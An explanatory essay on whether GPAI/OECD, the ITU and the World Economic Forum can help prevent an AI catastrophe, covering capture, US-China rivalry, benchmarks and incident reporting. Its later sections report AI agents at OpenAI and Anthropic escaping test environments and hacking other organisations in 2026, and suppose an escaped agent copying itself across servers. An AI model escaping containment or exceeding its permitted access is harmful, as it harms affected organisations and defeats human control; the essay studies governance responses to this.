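*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes another version of the argument, warning that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a perceived technological threat may expose it to regulatory capture. If every developer of a powerful model had to pay $50 million for safety tests, for example, Google could afford it and a new company might not, so the rule would reduce competition as well as risk. This is a good reason to design rules carefully, perhaps by limiting them to the largest models, but the same concern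 applies equally to expensive rules on privacy or discrimination.

Companies may also have an advantage in explaining what the danger is. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used their accounts of AI's past, present and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation. Senators who hear about a new danger mainly from the companies building AI will probably also hear about the remedy those companies prefer.

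But a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. Bengio and Stuart Russell have given similar warnings from universities, and both want controls that would cost the companies a lot. Birhane and colleagues' study also suggests that the industry relies more on other arguments than on extinction. The three narratives they found most often in support of capture were all reasons to worry less about AI: that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

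The claim that talk of extinction pushes present harms off the agenda fits the ITU especially badly, because extinction was barely on the agenda there. At the 2025 summit where organisers cut Birhane's slides, Bogdan-Martin played down the risk of extinction in her keynote, and the Commission's three themes don't mention it. Enthusiasm for using AI is a much better explanation of why critics worried about present harms and critics worried about extinction both feel ignored at the ITU.

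The two groups may also agree more about remedies than about reasons. Birhane told Goudarzi that "larger, bigger scale general AI has to go", and that small models built for particular purposes and managed with communities should replace it. She wants this because of the environmental damage, the treatment of workers and the concentration of power. A safety critic could welcome the same change because it would end the race to build the models most likely to escape control. Birhane also complained that a toaster has to pass stricter tests before sale than an AI model does, and many safety critics would agree.

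### Does company influence explain the neglect?

If companies set the agenda and the heads of AI companies fear a catastrophe, the agenda should include that risk. Several of them have said they want slower progress, or at least the option to slow down. Yet the Commission, which includes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, has no theme devoted to loss of control.

Part of the explanation may be that companies have different interests. Clark holds one of 44 seats, and the executives from FedEx and Vodafone probably have other concerns. A frontier developer might also be content with the present agenda. Its chief executive can warn of disaster in an interview with little harm to the business, but a call from the Commission for outside testing could delay the company's next model. Public warnings are therefore weak evidence of what a company asks for in private.

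Comparing the three bodies shows roughly the opposite of what one would expect if company influence were the main cause of silence about catastrophic risk. Companies have the most power at the Forum, yet its writers gave the strongest warning about loss of control. GPAI's ministers left catastrophe out of their February 2026 summary, although companies have the least power there. Three bodies are a tiny sample, though, and they differ in many other ways.

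The consultation before the UN's July 2026 dialogue supports the same view, because governments rather than companies put capacity-building first. Governments are in charge at the ITU and GPAI, and their own priorities explain much of the emphasis there on skills and access.

Company influence better explains why the remedies are weak. The Forum warns of losing control of AI but does not ask its partners for any demanding pledge on it. Companies that report under the Hiroshima framework resisted any ranking of their answers. In both cases, companies can acknowledge a danger without making a commitment that outsiders could use against them.

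The Commission could make its case easier to judge by publishing the proposals for its 2027 meeting and naming the members who made them. Outsiders could then see whether Clark or anyone else had asked for work on loss of control, and what happened to the request.

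## Do the United States and China set the agenda?

The United States helped decide what GPAI may do, and Chinese firms and institutes lead some of the ITU's work on AI standards. But neither government controls either body's agenda, and much of the emphasis on access to AI comes from other countries. The rivalry between the United States and China affects what governments can agree on more than which subjects they discuss.

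### How a race makes caution look like defeat

In the superpower narrative, AI is a contest between the United States and China, and the main danger is falling behind. A rule that slows an American company then looks like an advantage for China, even if the rule prevents accidents.

Suppose a government is considering making its companies test a new model for six months. It believes the tests would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, but raise the chance that its rival takes the lead from 40% to 50%. The tests are worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as losing the lead.

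If the rival delays too, the chance of losing the lead stays at 40%, and both countries are safer. Each would need a way to verify that the other had delayed, and an international body might help if both belonged to it.

People have used the AI race with China to argue against specific safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2024 campaign against a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

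The narrative can also weaken people in China who want stricter rules. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

Part of the narrative is accurate. The two countries do compete, and Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi Jinping urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. The evidence is weaker that both governments are rushing to build human-level AI and that the first to succeed will dominate permanently. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. But Chinese companies talk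 about both much as American ones do, and their government may change its mind as the technology improves.

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have promoted the race themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chip exports, and in 2024 he described a strategy in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. At Davos, he said that competition with rival countries made it hard to slow down. This is the clearest example of the superpower narrative at the Forum, but Amodei was speaking as a guest. The Forum's own writers had called for mutual restraint between the major powers in their 2024 risk report.

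### Why the United States joined GPAI

The United States was the last G7 country to agree to join GPAI, in May 2020. The Trump administration had argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reported that the administration also worried that GPAI would conflict with the OECD's principles. White House officials feared harm to American technology firms too, though GPAI could not regulate any company.

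Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said changes to GPAI's scope had helped bring the United States in. American negotiators had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

His other reason was China. In the opinion article *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (White House, 2020), he accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to find and punish people who criticised its response to the pandemic. He told Bloomberg that GPAI resembled an earlier American-led effort on 5G mobile networks, and that both were meant to set limits on Chinese companies expanding abroad. France's digital minister, Cédric O, had made a similar argument to the Americans, warning that their refusal to join would help China, according to *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (The Next Web, 2020).

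The superpower narrative made GPAI larger, because a sceptical US administration might have stayed out without it. But the United States also insisted on a body with fewer powers. This is strong evidence that the United States shaped GPAI's mandate, though it doesn't prove that US pressure ended the original plan for a scientific panel. Canada and France had already loosened that plan in 2018, and such a panel would not have set standards either.

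None of the objections officials gave in 2020 concerned catastrophic risk. The limits still affect it, because a common standard for testing dangerous abilities is one of the more useful things a body like GPAI could produce. Kratsios himself complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, yet he had helped to ensure that the democracies' new partnership would write no competing standards.

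### GPAI without China

The United States is still a member of GPAI, the OECD and the ITU. In January 2026 Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists them. They include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which Canada and France had modelled their first plan for GPAI. GPAI, the OECD and the ITU are not on the list, but the order says that the review of other organisations is continuing.

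The United States' membership of GPAI does not mean that it supports the body's work. The co-chairs' summary of GPAI's February 2026 Council meeting does not attribute positions to particular countries, so it does not show what the United States asked for or resisted (GPAI, 2026). Tanner and colleagues report that in June the G7 leaders, including Trump, did not mention the Hiroshima process in their summit texts, although the OECD had updated the process's reporting framework only weeks before. The omission is a poor sign for the part of GPAI's work that places the most demands on frontier developers, but all seven governments share responsibility for it.

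The United States is a member of GPAI, but China has never been one. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

China's absence from GPAI hardly matters for some purposes. If GPAI published a good method for finding out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, a laboratory in Beijing could still use it. The absence matters much more for anything that requires restraint. If GPAI asked an American company to delay a model, the company would point out that its Chinese competitors had not promised to do the same. Chinese developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download, so a criminal in a GPAI country could use a model that GPAI's members had no part in testing.

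American opposition would probably be a bigger obstacle to inviting China than GPAI's human rights condition, since the members admitted Saudi Arabia under that condition. With China as a member, GPAI could speak for nearly all frontier developers, but every report would need the consent of both the United States and China. GPAI may be more useful as a place where a large group of countries prepares a common position, which they then have to negotiate with China elsewhere.

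### China's role in ITU standards

China and the United States both belong to the ITU, but lately they have wanted different things from it. At the Doha conference, the United States tried to narrow the ITU's work on AI, while China asked for only modest changes. Chinese institutions have meanwhile been expanding the ITU's technical work.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, launched an initiative at the AI for Good summit in July 2026. It asks organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating foundation models. The initiative builds on F.748.44, the ITU's voluntary standard on benchmarking. According to Stokel-Walker, supporters are turning that standard into a working test system, which they describe as global public infrastructure.

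The ITU also started a focus group on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Its leaders are Chinese, and its next meeting will be in Hangzhou, China. ITU focus groups cannot approve standards, but their preparatory work often determines what the first draft looks like. Embodied AI may be relevant to catastrophic risk. According to Transformer, several prominent Chinese scientists believe that AI must be able to act in the physical world before it can match human intelligence.

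Chinese organisations do not run all of the ITU's work on AI. Huawei and China Mobile support its new group on verifying the identity of AI agents, which is closer to the problem of losing control of AI, but so do the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

China's advantage comes largely from taking part in the ITU's work. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, told the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of his colleagues in China, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". No ITU rule prevents American companies from doing the same.

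Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, cite a Chinese government report that China made 505 proposals in 2025 to two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Many concerned AI and the internet. The figure excludes proposals to the ITU and doesn't measure the quality of those it counts.

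### What control of a benchmark gives

The people who write a benchmark choose its questions, decide what counts as a good answer and set the weight of each part. A safety benchmark might have one part that measures how reliably a model refuses to help with weapons and another that measures how reliably it avoids disputed political subjects.

| | Weapons score | Politics score | Total if both parts count equally | Total if weapons count for 90% |
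|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 89.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 90 | 80 | 72 |

With equal weights, Model B scores as safer, although it is much more likely to help someone build a weapon. A ministry that buys the model with the highest total would get a different product depending on how a committee of engineers set the weights two years earlier. Companies would also train their next models to do well on whichever parts counted most.

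Wong and Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, fear something like this. They argue that China has treated model safety mainly as a matter of protecting the regime. CAICT has published a safety benchmark that includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims and historical questions. Under a Chinese domestic standard, developers should sample 4,000 items from any source of training data and reject the source if more than 200 of them (5%) contain "illegal and negative" information.

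Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if other countries copied these rules, an American company would have to build a separate model for each market, leave those markets to Chinese competitors, or censor its answers. Chinese companies would already comply. They also blame Washington for treating international standards bodies as an obstacle to innovation instead of competing in them.

Chinese officials describe the same activity as sharing. Li Lecheng, China's industry minister, told a session in Geneva that countries should follow "the principle of openness and inclusiveness" and build a global industry together. According to Tanner and colleagues, China presents itself as a partner that helps other countries develop their own AI, in contrast to what it portrays as an exclusive club. The argument is self-interested but has some force. Almost any country can work on a standard at the ITU, while most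 of the world's governments have no seat at GPAI. A health ministry with no testing staff might reasonably prefer a shared public test to the figures an American or Chinese company chooses to advertise.

The Western worry is plausible, but there is little evidence for it at the ITU. CAICT's political questions and the rule on training data are domestic, and Wong and Fedasiuk do not show that F.748.44 or the July initiative contains anything similar. Other ITU members could also object to a draft that did.

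Chinese institutions are at least encouraging the ITU to test large models. Like F.748.44, such tests can help prevent a catastrophe only if they cover dangerous abilities.

### Two rival structures

Both governments are also building groups of their own, which could draw attention and money away from the older bodies.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
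| Origin | Launched in December 2025 | Proposed by China's premier in July 2025 |
| Signatories by July 2026 | 24 | 29 |
| Main purpose | Secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths | Help countries cooperate on AI and build their own capacity |
| Who is missing | China | Every Western country and most of Africa |

Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration. At its June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department then offered funding for a system to speed chips and minerals through customs, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). These measures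 could make a chip shortage less likely, but they have little to do with keeping AI under human control.

China's organisation has a broader purpose but has achieved little so far. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai in July 2026. Juana Summers of the American radio network NPR, introducing Ruwitch's *Who should regulate global AI?* (2026), described the events there as an attempt by China to position itself as the global leader on AI. Some experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was mostly for show, with few clear commitments. Others questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. Several feared that the two together would encourage governments to see AI policy as a choice between two camps.

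Neither group has yet led governments to leave the older bodies in large numbers. Of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June, seven already took part in GPAI (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), and none of the seven has left it. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in the same summer that its ambassador co-chaired the UN's dialogue on AI. Kazakhstan, which also joined, has a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission. These governments seem happy to belong to several groups at once.

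However, a forum can keep its members and still lose importance, as GPAI would if ministers settled the questions they care about at a Pax Silica summit and sent junior officials to GPAI. The United States sent only a White House adviser to speak at the UN dialogue in July, and her remarks emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. It had hosted the Pax Silica summit a fortnight earlier, but one summer is too short to show a trend.

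### What other governments want

The AI for Good Global Commission chose access as its priority without the American or Chinese government as a member, although companies from both countries sit on it. There is also no sign that either government told others to put capacity-building first in the UN consultation.

Natorski's finding that states have the decisive say in setting agendas is also about states in general, not the United States and China in particular. At the ITU, each country has one vote, so these two have two votes out of 194.

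Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, offer some evidence that international organisations have not simply taken sides. They analysed 714 policy documents published by the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO between 2016 and March 2024, partly using ChatGPT, and found that the four organisations' approaches to AI complemented one another. The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because about 70% of the documents came from the OECD and NATO, and China belongs to neither. Disagreements between governments are also least likely to show in texts they have agreed on.

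The two powers can influence other countries without giving them instructions. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that many developing countries depend on the United States or China for the technology, and so put access to computing power and data ahead of writing their own rules. Worry about access has also made other rich countries less willing to adopt strict rules. In 2026, after the US government delayed the release of an American frontier model, several Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to such models. A government in that position might well hesitate to ask GPAI for a safety measure that Washington disliked. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the request would never appear on an agenda.

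The emphasis on access is therefore partly a free choice and partly a result of dependence. A minister who wants better hospitals would ask for AI tools even if the United States and China were on good terms, but she would have less reason to worry about offending either of them.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Rivals sometimes cooperate on the dangers they both fear most, and the United States and China have shown signs of doing so on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its account of their meeting. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published five months later, noted that the Trump administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue talks with China on AI, and that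 the two governments disagreed about how large a part the UN should play.

By 2026 the talks had resumed. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from GCSP, a Geneva security institute. The article argues that the major powers now recognise the same four extreme dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control.

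The article is right that similar worries now appear in American, Chinese and European rules, but in places it overstates how much the governments agree. It cites Trump's June 2026 order on early access to frontier models as a sign of agreement on testing before release, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the order does not directly mention testing. Two governments can also write similar domestic rules without trusting each other enough to share anything.

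The most concrete result came in September, when Xi spent three days in Washington. Both governments announced that they would establish a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an American company's agent escaped and started attacking Chinese servers, an official in Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing mistook it for an act of war. In principle, the channel addresses both escalation and loss of control.

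The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed at their private summit to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A month later the United States took that wording to a UN agency, proposing the same change to the ITU's resolution on AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent saying afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks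 of AI and keep it under human control, and that Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". These are statements by each leader rather than joint commitments, and the agreement on military AI is known only from Bessent's account.

The Shenzhen talks also showed how far apart the two governments remain. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Chatham House doubts that either side could accept an enforceable treaty at present. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees no reason to let others do so, and China will not give outside inspectors access to confidential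 models.

These talks suggest that the United States and China can discuss catastrophic risk despite their rivalry. But the talks took place outside GPAI, the ITU and the Forum, so other countries depend on what the two powers choose to tell them. If the escaped agent in the earlier example had also copied itself to servers in Brazil, the new channel would not require either power to tell the Brazilian government.

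## Could any of the three help prevent an AI catastrophe?

The OECD's work on AI incidents could show governments where control of AI is failing. The ITU could write technical standards that make AI agents easier to trace, and the Forum could persuade companies to make commitments. But none of the three can inspect a developer or order it to stop.

### What prevention would require

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions that international bodies might need to perform, from supporting safety research to controlling the computing power and data that developers use. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the paper, as did Yoshua Bengio. It credited the OECD, GPAI and the ITU with early work on only one of these functions, building consensus on AI's opportunities and risks. It named no international body that checked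 whether developers complied with safety standards.

Two of the eight functions, building frontier AI jointly and giving more countries access to it, mainly spread its benefits. The list has no separate entry for incident reporting or emergency coordination, both of which the escapes of 2026 have made more pressing. For catastrophic risk, the most important functions are scientific assessment, safety standards, incident reporting, verification, emergency coordination and enforcement.

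A shared scientific assessment gives governments a common account of the danger, so they don't have to begin every negotiation by arguing about whether it exists. Ho and colleagues pointed out that 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for a recent climate assessment, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel have since taken on this assessment role for AI. The UN General Assembly approved the 40-member panel in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

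Safety standards turn such findings into instructions, for example by specifying which tests a developer should run before connecting an agent to the internet. International bodies usually write standards slowly, and by the time they finish, developers may have moved on to systems that the tests don't fit. Incident reporting can help keep standards up to date by showing which safeguards have failed in practice.

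Verification means checking whether companies and governments do what they have promised. In the mildest form, they report on themselves, as companies do under the Hiroshima framework. In a stricter form, an outside body could review each country's rules and how well its regulators apply them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. In the strictest form, it could send inspectors into data centres. Governments find it harder to agree on more intrusive verification, partly because inspectors might learn their secrets. Negotiators failed to agree on a verification system for the treaty banning biological weapons.

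Training a frontier model takes so many chips that inspectors could in principle find the data centres involved, but this may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more groups could train one unnoticed.

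Emergency coordination covers the response after something has gone badly wrong. If an AI agent were spreading through servers in ten countries, someone would have to warn hospitals and power companies, and governments would need to agree on which systems to disconnect first. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it connects only those two governments.

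Enforcement gives a developer or a country a reason to comply when it would prefer not to. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse to import AI from places without international certification, much as they keep out aircraft from countries that ICAO has not certified. An international body could have considerable influence this way without fining anyone, if enough large markets acted on its findings.

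### Which body could do which job

| Function | GPAI and the OECD | ITU | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Partly: staff and experts publish good research, but governments must approve official reports | In support: it helps staff the UN's scientific panel | Little: its risk survey collects opinions |
| Safety standards | Partly: it can publish testing methods, but the United States joined GPAI on the understanding that it would not set standards | Yes for identifying and securing agents; it has little expertise in dangerous-capability tests | Partly: it can publish advice, which has no formal status |
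| Incident reporting | Yes: it has a common form and a public database | Partly: it could standardise the technical records that investigators need | Little: companies might share lessons privately, but outsiders would not see them |
| Verification | Little: staff check that company reports are complete, not that they are true | Little: it can standardise a test but cannot make a developer take it | Little: it depends on fees from the companies it would check |
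| Emergency coordination | Not yet: the OECD's head has suggested a response centre | Partly: it has contacts in almost every government and experience with disaster communications | Partly: it can reach many chief executives quickly |
| Enforcement | No | No, because its AI standards are voluntary | No |

The OECD's best match is incident reporting, and most of what it needs already exists, including a form that covers escapes from laboratories.

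The ITU is better suited to setting standards than its current programme suggests. Ho and colleagues name it, alongside ICAO, as a model for a body that sets standards and helps countries apply them, though they had in mind its general methods, not its work on AI. Helping countries apply standards matters as much as setting them. Digital Watch reports that the Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo warned in New Delhi in February 2026 that standards are not put into practice unless a country has an agency to enforce them. The ITU already trains officials in AI governance and could teach them to set up such an agency.

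The Forum's role would be narrower but still useful. It has no member governments, so it could ask a group of companies for a commitment without waiting for an international agreement. It would be a poor choice for verification because outsiders would have good reason to doubt a favourable verdict on a company that pays its fees, even if its staff did the work well.

### After an AI agent escapes

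In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Another frontier developer could disclose a similar escape tomorrow and publish a short account of it.

**In the first week,** the Forum could probably act fastest. Its staff could arrange a private call between the developer and the security chiefs of partner companies, who could then check their own systems. This would help a large bank that pays for membership, but not a hospital in Peru that has never dealt with the Forum.

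The OECD's incident monitor could list the escape within days, because it draws on news reports. OECD staff could also ask the developer to fill in the common form, which would give every government the same basic facts. The developer could decline, or leave out anything embarrassing.

The ITU's security study group would probably do nothing that week, because it works through scheduled meetings and written proposals. ITU staff could warn the telecommunications ministries they deal with, but their only information would be the developer's account.

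By the end of the first month, OECD staff could compare the escape with earlier ones. If several developers had filled in the form properly, staff might find that the agents had all been working with little supervision, or that the companies had been slow to notice. Experts could then suggest which safeguards to improve first. If staff had only news reports, the comparison would be much weaker.

The ITU's security group is already drafting identity standards for AI agents. A government or company could send it a proposal, for example that outside systems refuse any agent without valid credentials.

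The Forum's AI Global Alliance could hold a workshop on the escape and start writing advice. Its existing guide to agents is mainly for organisations that buy and use them, but this advice would have to be for the developers that test them. Some of those developers belong to the Alliance and would know more about the problem than the other participants, but they would also have a reason to prefer advice that is cheap to follow.

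Within the first year, the OECD could publish a full report if GPAI's member governments agreed, though the developer's home government could delay it. The OECD could also add questions about containment during testing to the Hiroshima framework. Most participating companies would then face them within a year, though a company could drop out to avoid answering.

The ITU might have a draft standard by then, or an approved one if no member raised a serious objection. Approval would take longer if governments decided that the standard affected policy. The Forum could have published its guide and held a session on the escape at Davos. It could also ask its larger partners to buy AI only from developers that disclose escapes promptly. If they agreed, developers that stayed silent would lose sales, which is the closest any of the three could come to enforcement.

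All this could make the next escape less likely or less harmful. But suppose the developer had said its agent reached three organisations when it had reached five. The Global Partnership, the ITU and the Forum could not demand the logs, question the engineers or order testing to stop while someone checked. They would learn the true number only if the developer, a victim or a journalist revealed it.

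### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has legal powers that the three bodies lack. Its AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models. OECD staff could have asked the same questions but would have had to accept whatever the companies chose to send.

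The Commission can investigate suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which could be €600 million for a developer with sales of €20 billion. The threat of such a fine gives a company a strong reason to take the Commission's questions seriously, even if the fine is never imposed.

Even with these powers, the Commission has been slow. OpenAI disclosed the escape in July, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and the requests went out in October. On 6 December Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. If an agent had still been spreading, it would have had five months to do so by December.

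The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents that matter most for loss of control. The AI Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during tests, so lawyers dispute whether it applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the inquiry raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers who disagree are right, Europe has much weaker powers over a model in the month before its release than once it is on sale.

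The Commission's duties are also to Europe, so it asked whether the agents had reached any organisations based in the EU. The answer would be of little use to a company in Kenya or Brazil. International bodies could pass on what the Commission learns to countries outside the EU, if EU law and commercial secrecy allowed it. The Commission could also ask developers to file the OECD's common form, which would combine the Commission's legal authority with the OECD's wider membership.

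### A safety mandate for the ITU

Governments could instruct the ITU to write standards for testing frontier models and containing AI agents. They could do this by revising its resolution on AI, without amending its founding treaty, the Constitution. Before the Doha conference, the United States opposed any change to the Constitution and argued that governments could better change the organisation's direction through "more dynamic mechanisms".

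The idea has some support. Governments in the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body, prepared a draft resolution, *New Res (AI)*, on ITU standards to "ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. China led the drafting, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Even this draft stayed within the ITU's telecommunications mandate.

Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau, told the 2026 AI for Good summit that standards were the most practical place to begin cooperating on AI governance. He has an interest in saying so, but governments agree on ITU standards every year and have agreed on very little else about AI.

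The main objection to a wider mandate is that consensus is slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told the same summit that agreement among all member states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. The Doha conference did reach consensus, but on a modest programme. Of the eight priorities that Gibson lists, only one mentions safe use, and it is about children. The United States was trying to end the ITU's work on AI governance, so a broad safety mandate had little chance in Doha, and the next regular conference is in 2030.

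Opponents could also question whether the ITU has enough expertise. In New Delhi, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared AI standards to the distance aircraft must keep from one another on a runway. Regulators set that distance only after much research, testing and simulation. Nobody has done comparable work on how to contain a frontier agent, and the people best placed to do it are at AI companies and national testing institutes rather than the ITU, which is a telecommunications agency.

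A narrower approach avoids most of these problems. The ITU's security group already works on AI agents under the present mandate, and it would not need a decision by the full membership to produce standards for identifying them and recording what they do. Tests for dangerous capabilities could stay with the national institutes until the methods are good enough to standardise.

### Stronger reporting through the OECD

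GPAI's member governments could require frontier developers to report serious escapes on the common form within, for example, 72 hours. The OECD would collect the reports, remove commercial secrets and share them with other governments. If that worked, the system could become the response centre that Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, suggested in New Delhi. Digital Watch notes that the centre's legal authority remains unsettled. The centre would need at least the right to receive confidential reports and contact affected countries directly.

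Companies will hide near misses if reporting them leads straight to a fine. One suggestion from New Delhi was to protect companies from legal and commercial penalties when they share such information. Similarly, an American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. That protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a scheme for AI would need similar exceptions. Otherwise, a developer could cause serious harm through carelessness and escape punishment by reporting it.

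The hardest problem for an OECD scheme is China's absence. A Chinese developer could repeat an accident that had already happened elsewhere because nobody had told it, and Chinese companies would have no duty to report their own accidents. Ho and colleagues say that like-minded countries can decide faster as a club but may find it harder to bring others in later. The OECD could reduce the problem, without giving China a vote, by accepting reports from any country and sending urgent warnings to non-members.

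This is probably the most useful change any of the three bodies could make soon. The form and the database already exist, and governments could begin with a handful of companies. They would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, because a record of escapes is also useful to someone who fears only fraud or data theft.

### Seats for independent experts

Critics of the AI for Good Global Commission have asked the ITU to add academics and civil society groups. Governments could also give independent safety researchers seats on the Commission, GPAI's Steering Group and the Forum's Board of Trustees. These researchers could ask why no project dealt with loss of control, and might notice when a proposed safeguard would not work.

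There is little reason to expect that appointing researchers concerned about catastrophic risk would achieve much by itself. Bengio co-chaired a GPAI working group and Stuart Russell was vice-chair of a Forum council, yet neither body made loss of control a main part of its programme. Even a well-known adviser who attends every meeting can have no influence over the budget.

Experts would need some power as well as seats. GPAI could let its experts publish an assessment once a year without government approval, with a note that it does not represent members' views. The ITU's Commission could promise a written answer to every proposal from its independent members. These rights would require few resources. They would be useful because a public refusal is harder to defend than a private one, but governments and companies may resist them for the same reason.

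Choosing the experts is also hard. Someone who studies pandemics will notice different dangers from someone who studies deceptive AI, and both may know little about a welfare office that wrongly cuts off payments. Ho and colleagues warn that broad representation can make it harder to reach scientific agreement on such a disputed subject. A small panel with one well-defined task, such as reviewing reports of escaped AI agents, would avoid much of this problem.

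### A new body

The most ambitious proposal is the framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues set out in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation. In this kind of treaty, governments first agree on aims and institutions, then add detailed obligations in separate agreements called protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting harmful chemicals in 1987. For AI, the protocols could require international licences for risky systems and ban the most dangerous ones.

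A treaty body could in principle combine standards, verification and enforcement, which GPAI, the ITU and the Forum cannot do even together. Ho and colleagues suggest offering countries access to advanced AI or computing power as a reward for joining.

The strongest objection to a treaty is that the United States, which has the most frontier developers, would probably stay out. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Common Dreams. The United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel, even though the panel cannot impose requirements. A treaty without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI computing power, and American companies could keep building the systems it was meant to restrict. China would then have little reason to accept limits.

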